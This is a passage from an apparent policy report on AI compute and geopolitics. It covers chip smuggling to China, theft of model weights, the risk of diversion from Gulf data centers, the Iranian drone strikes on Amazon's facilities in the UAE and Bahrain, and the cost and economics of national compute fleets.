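The last two rows give computing power in H100s, not the number of chips. Epoch AI combined two methods. It first added up public allegations of smuggling from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. This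 method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's other method draws on reporters' interviews with dealers in China who sell banned chips. It multiplies the likely number of dealers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI gives more weight to the first method because court documents often state quantities.

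The three estimates look similar partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built its estimate on the one from CNAS (2025), and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's model of the Chinese market for its second method. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the computing power in the list of known cases, and nobody has been convicted at trial in either case. If most of Megaspeed's missing chips turn up in a warehouse, the list's total will fall considerably.

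Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap consists of AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, it represents about 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone. However, trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through free-trade zones. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes were among the likely buyers of restricted Nvidia chips.

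On the combined evidence, the total is likely in the hundreds of thousands of H100s, although the exact figure is a guess. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had.

### Stolen weights and borrowed skills

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and can run the model on other chips. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a single drive, whereas a thief would have to transport, power and repair stolen chips.

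Two documented leaks of AI models began with people who had legitimate access. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online soon after the company had shared it with selected researchers. In 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither incident involved a data center in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, but hosting a frontier model in another country gives more people this kind of access and puts the machines within reach of another state's security services.

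Export law does little to protect model weights. The November 2026 rule removed the diffusion rule's license category for them, according to Morrison Foerster, so the main protection is the developer's own security. A developer can also avoid the risk by keeping its newest model in its home country and serving foreign users from there.

Skills and designs are even harder to track than chips. An engineer who has learned to keep 10,000 chips working together can use that experience at the next job, and most such job changes are legal. In the clearest case of theft, a California jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese companies. An insider stole these secrets at Google's own offices, so location is only part of the problem.

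The most serious allegation in the Gulf is that G42 gave Huawei technology that helped improve two Chinese air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that this claim appeared in a 2022 US intelligence assessment. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, writes that G42 called the accusation "false and defamatory" and that the Biden administration had considered blacklisting the company. The assessment could be wrong, outsiders can't examine it, and it predates G42's break with its Chinese suppliers. If it is right, it is still the best reason to worry about what G42's engineers learn from their American partners, because personal contacts can continue after Huawei's servers are gone.

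### Are the Gulf campuses a diversion risk?

Critics of the Gulf deals also point out that G42's investment arm held about $100 million of ByteDance shares. They worry about Dubai, a major re-export center where BIS has blacklisted companies for allegedly sending American goods to Russia and Iran. They are also concerned about the number of chips. Mattone puts the Abu Dhabi campus's eventual capacity at 2.5 million processors, although one to two million is more realistic for 5 gigawatts of current chips. The July 2026 rule sets no cap, and critics fear the UAE could rent some of this capacity to Chinese customers.

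Defenders answer that chips would be hard to steal from a campus. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs well over a tonne, needs liquid cooling and draws as much power as a small factory. Removing 5,000 chips would require taking out about 70 racks, which would cut the site's electricity use by up to 15 megawatts. The preliminary agreement also allotted four-fifths of the chips to American companies, which answer to US courts. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that the chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42 made that argument about its new status and called some of the commentary inaccurate.

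G42 would also risk far more by diverting chips than a small trading company would, such as a reseller in Singapore that can close down and start again under another name. G42 could lose access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, its partnerships with Microsoft and OpenAI, and much of the value of its unfinished data halls.

The defenders have the better argument on resale. None of the cases in Epoch AI's list involves a Gulf operator, and the largest went through intermediaries far less conspicuous than G42. This clean record is weak evidence because the campus had no confirmed capacity in mid-November, but the physical obstacles to resale will remain when it fills with chips. Dubai's traders are a separate risk that would exist without the campus.

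The defenders are less convincing on rental. Renting chips to an excluded user leaves every rack in place, so checking the hardware would not reveal it, and an American operator may not prevent it. The Information reported in 2024 that Oracle, one of the planned operators in Abu Dhabi, had rented Nvidia chips in the United States to ByteDance. That was legal at the time, and large rentals of this kind now need a license. But a Chinese company could still rent through a customer that looks independent, and an operator with unused capacity may not investigate that customer closely.

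G42's incentives could change too. Once it has several hundred thousand chips, losing future supplies would hurt it less, especially if Huawei has good chips to spare by then.

### What a leak would add to China's supply

Suppose the UAE receives 500,000 GB300s, the most the preliminary agreement reportedly allowed in one year, and 1, 5 or 10% of them end up serving Chinese users. At 2.5 H100s per GB300, those shares would equal 12,500, 62,500 or 125,000 H100s.

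ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, equivalent to roughly 480,000 H100s.

| Leak | Chips | In H100s | Share of China's total | Compared with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | Compared with Huawei's 2026 plan |
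|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 12,500 | 0.4% | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 25,000 | 62,500 | 2% | 9% | 13% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 125,000 | 4% | 19% | 26% |

ChinaTalk puts China's total at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100s, so a 10% leak could be 3 to 7% of that total. The comparison with Huawei is also uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a deliberately generous scenario in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026. If those were all as fast as the 910C, a 10% leak would equal only 8% of Huawei's output.

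Legal sales could exceed any of these leaks. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million H200-class chips to China, eight times the computing power of a 10% leak. Few had shipped by July, but a government willing to approve such sales can't consistently call a 1% leak from Abu Dhabi a disaster. The leaked chips would be newer, though, and BIS would have had no chance to refuse the buyer.

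A leak could also matter to American officials even if it barely added to China's total compute. That compute is spread over many companies, and most of it is in use. If a single military laboratory got all 5,000 chips in the 1% case, it could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about nine days.

It is hard to imagine 10% of the program's chips physically leaking without anyone noticing almost 700 missing racks. G42's share is a fifth of the program, so it would have to lose half of its chips, or American companies would have to lose some of theirs. A 10% leak through rental would require only contracts that give excluded users access to the chips.

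## Who can seize, switch off or destroy a foreign-operated data center

The host government can seize a foreign-operated data center, the government that controls its suppliers can cut off chips and services, and an enemy can bomb it. No government has seized a large AI data center. Sanctions and export orders have cut off services several times, usually for one customer or for a few weeks. Iranian attacks did more lasting harm in 2026, when Amazon lost its entire cloud region in Bahrain.

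### What a host state would gain by seizure

If a Gulf government sent police into an American-run campus with 35,000 GB300 chips, it would by evening control the data halls, substations, cooling plant and chips worth more than $1 billion.

The data and model weights would be harder to get. Operators encrypt their disks, and the developer can revoke the keys from abroad. If the police cut the power to prevent the revocation, they would also erase any keys in the machines' working memory. But a model normally has to be decrypted while it runs, so a state that had recruited an administrator beforehand might still copy it.

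The hardware would wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had ruined a chip, which is pessimistic, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of 9% a year. At that rate, the seized campus would lose about 3,200 chips in the first year and still have three quarters of its original chips after three years. Losing the engineers would hurt sooner, because few people can keep tens of thousands of chips working together. Nvidia would also stop sending security fixes and new chips.

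Oil states have faced some of these problems. When Iran nationalized its British-run oil industry in 1951, British technicians left, buyers stayed away, and exports almost stopped until after the 1953 coup. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980 and kept many of their engineers. AI chips, unlike oil, would lose value during a stoppage as long as Iran's, so a government that wants more control over a campus would do better to buy out the foreign owners gradually and keep their engineers.

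Stargate UAE may contain little American property to seize, because G42 is building the data halls and probably owns the chips. Abu Dhabi could take control by evicting the American operators, but it would then have to run the cluster without them or further chips from the United States.

A supplier can retaliate quickly when a government intervenes in a foreign-owned company. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. Nexperia makes simple chips and the Dutch never took ownership, but a state that seized an AI data center would be just as exposed to retaliation by the country that controls the next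 step in the supply chain.

Investment treaties require states to compensate foreign owners for seized property. They usually let the owner sue the state before an international tribunal and, if it wins, pursue the state's assets in other countries. A claim can take longer to resolve than chips remain useful. ConocoPhillips filed a claim over Venezuela's oil seizures in 2007 and won $8.7 billion in 2019. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain but none with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India. American companies in those three countries can buy political-risk insurance or invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host state.

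### Pressure without seizure

A host government can get much of what it wants without removing the operator. It can delay the permit for the next data hall, refuse visas to a few dozen specialists, or reduce the power supply and blame a shortage. Kazakhstan's grid company cut off cryptocurrency miners during a real shortage in January 2022, which shows how fast a state can cut power to large computing sites.

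A host country can also put pressure on a foreign operator through its local employees. In September 2021 Russian officials threatened to prosecute Google's employees in Russia unless the company removed an opposition voting app from its store. Google and Apple removed the app as voting began. A host country could use the same threat to enforce an order for customer data, much as a US court can enforce one under the CLOUD Act.

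An operator can protect itself by keeping administrator passwords and encryption keys outside the country, so that local staff cannot hand them over. This also reduces the host government's control over the machines on its territory. Quiet pressure is a more realistic danger than seizure because it lets the host keep the engineers and the supply of chips, but a government that uses it often will find it harder to attract new investors.

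### When the supplier's government cuts off service

US sanctions can forbid American companies to serve a named person or organization. BIS can revoke an export license, blacklist an operator or restrict software updates. Under these measures, a customer can lose a hosted model within minutes and a rented cloud account within a day, but chips that it owns and runs will keep working.

No one has shown that Nvidia can switch its chips off remotely. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected back doors, and Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switch. Russia is the best test so far of cutting off a country's supply of new chips. Nvidia stopped selling there in March 2022, but the state-owned bank Sberbank already had two supercomputers with Nvidia chips and launched its own chatbot, GigaChat, in April 2023. Sanctions made it harder for Russia to expand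 and modernize its computing, but they did not stop the machines it already had.

Customers of hosted services have less protection, as the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague found. The Trump administration sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the ICC during the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". Who closed the account is still disputed. The case shows that sanctions on one person can interrupt a foreign institution's work, but not that Microsoft would cut off the whole court. The ICC still took that risk seriously enough to plan a move to German open-source office software.

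Sanctions imposed by governments other than the United States can also lead an American supplier to cut off service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it, although India had not joined those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored service within days. A local court can evidently help when the supplier has a large business in the country, but Nayara had no email in the meantime.

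The broadest cutoff came in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Customers inside and outside the US lost access for 19 days, and a country would have lost it even if it had hosted every GPU that served those models. An older model, or an open-weight one on the customer's own machines, would have kept running, so the case supports having a second model ready more than it supports building a data center.

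### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud sites in the UAE. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. More strikes on Bahrain followed:

| 2026 | What Amazon or officials confirmed | What Iran claimed |
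|---|---|---|
| March 1 | two UAE sites struck; one Bahrain site damaged by a strike nearby | it attacked the Bahrain site to learn how it served enemy forces |
| Later in March | drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region | no specific claim |
| Early April | fire at an unnamed company's site in Bahrain; a second Amazon zone there failed | it "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's site |
| July 21 | no new damage | its cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain |

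The April fire was probably at Amazon's site, but Bahrain's Interior Ministry did not name the company and Amazon declined to comment, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The evidence for the July strike is much weaker. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed it while fighting with the United States was intensifying, and BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or Washington. The Bahrain region was already offline, so even a real hit might not have interrupted any service. Some later news reports still treated the July strike as fact.

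Counts of the damaged sites differ because some sources count buildings and others count availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers that Amazon keeps physically separate from its other zones so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the rest. The UAE and Bahrain regions had three zones each. Amazon's count of three damaged sites refers to buildings on March 1. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists two UAE zones as knocked out and one Bahrain zone as impaired. Amazon said drones directly struck both UAE buildings, but CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* cites a Business Insider report that one had a small fire after an indirect impact.

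The other building lost server racks, including more than a dozen racks of rented servers, and had over an inch of water on the floor. Amazon said the strikes had also damaged structures and power supplies, and that firefighting had added to the water damage.

Customers quickly noticed the disruption, and Christian lists outages at three large Emirati banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app. The disruption was mostly regional. Amazon told customers to restore their backups in other regions and send traffic there, but those who could not legally move their data abroad had to wait.

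At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months. On September 15, it said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Amazon said most customers had already moved. Those who lost data had relied on copies within one region, which protect against a fire in one building but not against a war.

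None of these sites was a large AI campus. A strike on such a campus would do a different kind of harm, because a developer keeps copies of its model weights elsewhere but cannot quickly replace 50,000 chips. Iran has also threatened the "total and complete destruction" of Stargate UAE, according to Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* says G42 was one of only two non-American companies on an Iranian list of 29 technology targets, and argues that G42 became a target because it sided with Washington.

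Iran said it wanted to find out what Amazon's sites did for enemy forces. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, but RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether those sites served the military. A data center that also does military work can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker can rarely judge this because cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs and can move it between regions.

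### Is the Gulf still a good place to build?

Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* reported that Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. Constellation sells electricity to American data centers, so he has an interest in keeping them in the United States. Judging by the damage in March, one cheap drone would be unlikely to destroy a whole campus. It could still shut one down, because knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out in Kahn (2026), *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

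Mohammed Soliman argues in a Middle East Institute analysis from May that the case for building in the Gulf has not changed. State funds there can spend $30–50 billion on a gigawatt of computing and wait decades for a return. Energy is cheap, and a signal's round trip between the Gulf and South Asian users takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the eastern United States. He also notes that Taiwan built its chip industry under constant threat of invasion. Soliman rejected the idea that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (July 2026).

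His point about money is convincing, at least as a prediction that Gulf governments will keep building. His argument about speed is weaker. A delay of a tenth of a second matters in a spoken conversation, but hardly matters when an AI agent takes an hour to finish a task, and is irrelevant to training. Insurance could also cancel out the savings from cheap energy. A one-gigawatt site running at 70% of capacity uses about 6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so electricity that costs 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour saves about $180 million. If the site costs $38 billion, as Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, extra insurance costing half a percent of that each year would use up the savings.

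Soliman is encouraged by the Gulf's air defenses, which stopped about 95% of Iran's drones. Of the 5,208 launched by May 6, 253 hit something. At that rate, and if each drone's chances were independent, 20 drones aimed at one campus would have a 63% chance of at least one hit, and 50 would have a 92% chance. Fifty drones would cost $2.5 million at $50,000 each, a high estimate for the type Iran uses. National defenses that work well on average are therefore not enough to protect a campus that an enemy has singled out.

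Investors are divided over building in the Gulf. The British developer Pure DC paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion, while the investment company Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion partnership in Qatar. In September an adviser to data-center operators said local investors were undeterred and international ones were split, according to The Nightly's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026). American cloud companies answer to shareholders and can build elsewhere, and OpenAI had still not signed its lease in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf may therefore build its data centers and then struggle to find tenants for them.

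### Hardening, burying and spreading

Soliman suggests earth banks around buildings, spare power and cooling, and open ground that leaves low-flying drones without cover. Governments could also put air defenses at the largest campuses, as the UAE was preparing to do around Stargate, or rely on the national system. On-site defenses suit a few huge campuses, where the same interceptors protect tens of billions of dollars of equipment, but would be wasteful at dozens of small ones.

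The UAE is also considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Rock and concrete would protect the chips, but a 200-megawatt site gives off nearly 200 megawatts of heat, which has to leave through equipment on the surface. Its power lines and substations would probably be exposed too. An attacker could still shut the site down, but the owner would have to repair chillers rather than replace scarce chips.

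Emirati officials plan to spread the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus across the country. If they divided 5 gigawatts equally among 25 sites, losing one would remove 4% of the capacity. Spreading out the sites works well for inference but less well for large training runs. All 25 sites would also be within range of the same missiles, so the operator would still need capacity in another region.

Protecting data is much cheaper. A ministry can keep an up-to-date copy of its records abroad if the law allows. In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament allowed public bodies to move data to foreign clouds. Gulf governments still had strict localization laws when the drone attacks began, and according to Responsible Statecraft these laws kept their most sensitive data at the sites under attack. These governments could allow encrypted backups abroad and keep the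 keys at home, or store the copies in a data embassy like Estonia's.

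## Whether national AI compute pays for itself

At late-2026 prices, a government that keeps its own chips busy pays less than a third of what it would pay to rent the same computing short-term. Owning chips that sit idle 70% of the time would still be cheaper than renting by the hour, but only if rents stay high for years, and in November there were signs that they were slipping.

### What an hour on an owned chip costs

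The cost of a chip-hour is:

(purchase cost − resale value) ÷ (years of use × 8,760 × utilization) + power, staff and finance

Utilization is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which a chip does paid or useful work. Interest and salaries continue while the chip is idle, so their hourly cost also has to be divided by utilization. Power costs depend mostly on use.

Suppose a government buys 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports an analyst estimate of about $4 million for a rack of this generation, or $55,600 for each of its 72 chips. If the government uses the chips for five years and then sells them for a tenth of the price, each one loses $50,000 in value. *Adding It Up* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, puts the cost of a data center at $14–16 million per megawatt for IREN, a company that builds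 AI capacity for cloud customers. At that price, each chip's share of the building costs about $34,000. Epoch AI converts building costs into a yearly charge of 13% of the total, including financing.

The table also assumes 7% interest on the chips, electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 50 staff who cost $200,000 a year each.

| Cost per hour of use | 80% utilization | 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|
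| Chip's loss of value | $1.43 | $3.81 |
| Interest on the chip | $0.31 | $0.81 |
| Building | $0.63 | $1.67 |
| Staff | $0.14 | $0.38 |
| Power | $0.47 | $0.47 |
| Total | $2.98 | $7.14 |

If the chips run continuously, the same assumptions give a cost of about $9.6 million per megawatt a year. Epoch AI estimates $8.5 million per megawatt for a one-gigawatt American site with slightly older chips and cheaper electricity. Its estimate rises to about $13 million if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 million if it lasts seven. The table leaves out repairs and insurance, and insurance could be expensive in a war zone.

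### Which rent to compare it with

The B300, a close relative of the GB300, rented for $10.85 an hour on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, owning is cheaper than renting for any fleet with more than about 19% utilization. The break-even utilization would rise to 44% if rents fell to $5 an hour, and to 79% if they fell to $3. A buyer has to guess the average rent over five years, and today's price is a weak predictor of it.

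Customers who commit for longer pay much less. Cape Fear Advisors collected prices per megawatt from company disclosures, and the last column converts them to the power needs of a GB300:

| Contract | Per megawatt per year | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40 million | $10.30 |
| IREN, three years | over $20 million | over $5.10 |
| Nvidia renting from IREN, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.70–4.80 |
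| Nscale's average, five years or more | $13.45 million | $3.50 |
| Microsoft renting from IREN, five years | $9.7 million | $2.50 |

The conversion is rough because the contracts cover different chips and started at different times, and CoreWeave does not disclose how it measures its megawatts. It still shows that the hourly price can be misleading, because a customer with a five-year contract pays for every hour, used or not. Microsoft's rate is $3.10 per useful hour at 80% utilization and $8.30 at 30%, close to the cost of owning at the same utilization. For a government that can get such a rate, finding users matters more than choosing between a purchase and a long lease.

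### How fleets become stranded

Stranded chips are working chips that earn too little to justify their cost. The best-documented state-backed case of this is in China. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments there had announced more than 500 data-center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that Chinese media reported that as much as 80% of new computing capacity was unused. That July, Reuters reported utilization of 20 to 30% and government plans for a national network to sell the surplus. At 20% utilization, the GB300 in the example would cost about $10.50 per useful hour, nearly as much as renting one in November 2026.

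Many of the Chinese centers had no committed customers. Local officials wanted to show growth, and some investors had no experience with AI. Developers then needed fewer training clusters and more inference capacity near their users, and remote sites were poorly suited to this. The surplus was also hard to pool because the centers used Nvidia, Huawei and other chips that need different software. These figures predate the 2026 surge in demand, so utilization has probably risen since.

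India's subsidized pool had a milder version of the same problem. Fewer than half of its chips were in use in February 2026, despite low prices.

A late grid connection can leave chips idle while they lose value. If the 10,000 GB300s wait a year for power, each loses $10,000 of its value and costs another $3,900 in interest. The total is $139 million, not including the cost of the empty building. A government can avoid most of this loss by ordering the chips only when the substation is nearly ready, but it may then wait longer for delivery.

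Older chips gradually lose value as newer ones come out. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips provides about 1.8 times as much computing per dollar of investment as one with the previous generation, and about twice as much per gigawatt. Bernstein expects operators to keep old chips running as long as computing is scarce, but an operator that can't get more electricity may still have to replace working chips with better ones.

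### Older chips that kept earning

The recent shortage is the best evidence against assuming that chips quickly become worthless. CoreWeave told investors that its prices had risen by about 25% across its GPU types in July 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave also renewed a contract for A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, for three years on terms typical of a one-year deal. A government that bought A100s in 2021 and kept them in heavy use would have done better than most forecasts suggested. This supports the example's assumption of five years of use, and perhaps a resale value above 10%.

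By late November the market looked weaker. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had seen start-ups quietly seeking other companies to take over their capacity. Michael Parekh's newsletter reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic had returned some chips. However, EconoTimes recorded weekly price gains for the older H100 and H200. A few weeks are too short to establish a trend, but a fleet ordered now would depend on market conditions when it opens.

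Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents rose during the year while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell sharply. Token prices fell mainly because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses' use of AI grew much faster than their spending on it. A national operator that sells finished AI services would have to match those token prices, so it could lose money even with every chip in use. A ministry that only wants to summarize documents may spend less by buying tokens than by buying or renting chips.

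### A fixed fleet's share of the world

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Suppose total installed capacity grows at the same rate. This is an assumption, because installed capacity also includes chips from earlier years and loses those that owners retire. A country that buys once and then stops would see its share shrink like this:

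| Years after purchase | Share of the original share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% |

If the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold each year, a country that started with 1% of it and added none would have 0.064% after three years. If the world's compute doubled each year instead, the country would have 0.125%. To keep its share at the faster rate, it would have to multiply its own compute by 2.5 every year, which no program described so far plans to do.

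The 10,000-chip fleet equals about 25,000 H100s, so it would start at only roughly 0.1% of the world total at the end of 2025. It would need 31 megawatts. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts at just 40 campuses that they expect to open in 2027.

A shrinking share of global AI compute matters for a government that wants to influence other countries or keep a domestic developer at the frontier. Hospitals and universities can still run the same jobs on the machines.

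### What 10,000 chips could train

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some took far fewer operations.

A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, which is a reasonable but not guaranteed rate, the calculation is:

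10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days

The run would use 28 million chip-hours and cost about $83 million at the 80% figure in the first table. Britain's Isambard-AI would need almost a year and a half to complete it, and Germany's JUPITER about four months. By this measure alone, a medium-sized country can afford to train a model comparable to some of the best of 2026.

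The threshold may understate how much computing a national laboratory would need. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" allows for the strongest models to have used more. According to IT之家, Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. A national laboratory without those methods would need more computing for the same result. If it were a third as efficient, the training run would take almost a year.

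A developer also needs computing to test many designs on smaller models, generate and filter training data, repeat failed runs and check the finished model for dangerous behavior. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a small part went into the final training of released models. If the final run accounted for a tenth of a national laboratory's computing, 10,000 chips would need more than three years for the whole project. By then the model would probably be far behind the frontier, and the laboratory would still need chips to serve it to users.

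### Jobs and taxes

Local jobs are a weak reason to subsidize a data center. In a 2024 study, legislative auditors in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people full-time, compared with about 1,500 at the peak of construction. Bernstein estimates that the largest sites have a staff of 8 to 10, which presumably leaves out security guards, contractors and the engineers who run the software. The chips and building in the example cost about $890 million, or about $18 million for each of the 50 permanent jobs.

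The tax evidence is better, at least for some local governments. In the five Virginia localities with established data-center markets, the industry provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue, but the state gave up $928 million in sales tax in fiscal year 2023 to attract it. The local revenue comes from private companies that pay property tax on expensive equipment. A government that owns the equipment collects no new money by taxing itself, and one that grants a foreign operator a long tax holiday may collect little.

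Spillovers, such as new companies and better-trained engineers, could be worth more than the taxes, but they are much harder to measure. The British survey of AIRR users, for example, had no comparison group, and some users would have found computing power elsewhere.

### When a loss may be worthwhile

The strongest case for accepting a loss is insurance against a foreign cutoff. If rents fall to $5 an hour and the 10,000-chip fleet is busy only 30% of the time, owning costs $2.14 more per useful hour than renting, or about $56 million a year. That premium is reasonable if a cutoff would cost the country $1 billion and has more than about a 6% chance of happening each year. But the fleet protects the country only if it has a suitable model and staff who can run it. Most emergency services also need far fewer chips, so a government could buy 1,000 for its essential services and save most of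 the premium.

Building skills is a better argument for national compute in countries with few experienced engineers. People learn to run a large cluster by doing it, and customers of a foreign cloud provider don't get that practice because the provider runs the cluster for them. Model developers, however, can learn on rented machines, as Japan's GENIAC teams did. Bargaining power is the least convincing reason for a one-time purchase, because the country's share of world capacity shrinks quickly. A modest national cluster can still help a government negotiate prices with a cloud company, since the government can credibly threaten to move some of its work to its own machines.

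### Alternatives to ownership

A long rental contract suits a government with steady demand and good credit. According to Cape Fear Advisors, IREN borrows at about 7% for its Microsoft contract and 9% for customers with weaker credit, so a creditworthy government could lower a domestic operator's borrowing costs by signing a contract. The operator would bear the construction risk and own the aging chips at the end. The government would still pay for hours it doesn't use, so the contract should let it sublet them.

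Countries can reduce idle time by pooling their chips. If five countries each own 2,000 chips and use them 30% of the time, together they do the work of 3,000 chips running constantly. A shared machine with 3,750 chips could do the same work at 80% utilization and would save about $560 million in chips and buildings. Pooling saves less if all five countries want the machine in the same weeks, and it requires each country to trust the host.

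Data and people may be the best investment for a country that already leaves half its computing pool idle. At 80% utilization, the 10,000-chip fleet costs about $209 million a year, enough to employ around 1,000 researchers at $200,000 each. The Latam-GPT team needed less than 1% of that to adapt an existing model on rented cloud computing. Researchers still need some computing, so it makes sense to fund the teams first, rent what they need, and buy chips once they have kept the rented ones busy for a year or two.

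## Should frontier AI be trained in autocratic states?

Gulf governments can offer American AI developers land, electricity and money at a time when many American communities oppose new data centers. Opponents of building there fear that hosting data centers will give rulers whom voters can't remove lasting power over a technology that armies and police forces want. The case for building in the Gulf is stronger for running finished models than for training new ones.

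### The case for building in the Gulf

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American alliance. It said failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that would send those countries to America's rivals. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, measured American success by market share, meaning whether most of the world runs on American technology or on Huawei's.

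Supporters also expect the US to gain influence by supplying compute. "Compute is the most effective U.S. lever to shape the global AI landscape," Janet Egan of CNAS (2025) said. Her support for the Gulf projects is conditional. CNAS recommended continuing to develop secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to stop the two countries from overtaking the US in compute.

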